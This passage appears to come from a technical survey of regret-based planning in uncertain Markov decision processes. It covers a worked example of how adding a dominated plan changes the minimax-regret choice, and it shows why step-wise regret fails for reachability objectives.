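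The experiments measure every plan by its maximum regret, the quantity the new algorithm minimises. They show that the algorithm minimises regret well, but not that regret is a better goal than worst-case or average cost. For Delage and Mannor's method, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports only that global optimisation led to useful solutions in practice.

Minimising maximum regret has its own weakness, because adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which plan is selected. In the three-plan example, C had the smallest maximum regret, 0.22. Suppose the robot gains a fourth plan that always succeeds in model 1 and always fails in models 2 and 3. Its maximum regret is 0.95, but it raises the best value in model 1 from 0.90 to 1. The maximum regret is now 0.32 for C and 0.30 for B, so the rule selects B instead.

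Most of this work uses rewards or costs. Rigter and colleagues minimise the cost of reaching a goal, and Delage and Mannor maximise reward. The 2026 regret method by Lutz and colleagues uses discounted reward, which is also the main subject of Grand-Clément's 2026 notes. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* and the work of Raskin and Sankur use logical objectives, but the former optimises a percentile and the latter a worst case, and neither tests the criteria against each other.

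Results for costs may not carry over to formulas. Rigter and colleagues compute regret by adding up, step by step, how much worse each action is than the best one. For the probability of reaching a goal in model i, the corresponding loss would be

$$V_i^*(s)-\sum_{s'}\delta_i(s,a,s')\,V_i^*(s')$$

where $V_i^*$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal and $\delta_i$ is the transition probability. Suppose a robot can reach the goal with certainty but waits instead. Each step of waiting loses nothing, because the robot could still go to the goal later, so the losses add up to 0 even if it waits forever and its true regret is 1. In the cost setting, endless waiting has infinite cost, which rules it out. A regret planner for temporal logic needs another way to exclude it, such as a deadline.
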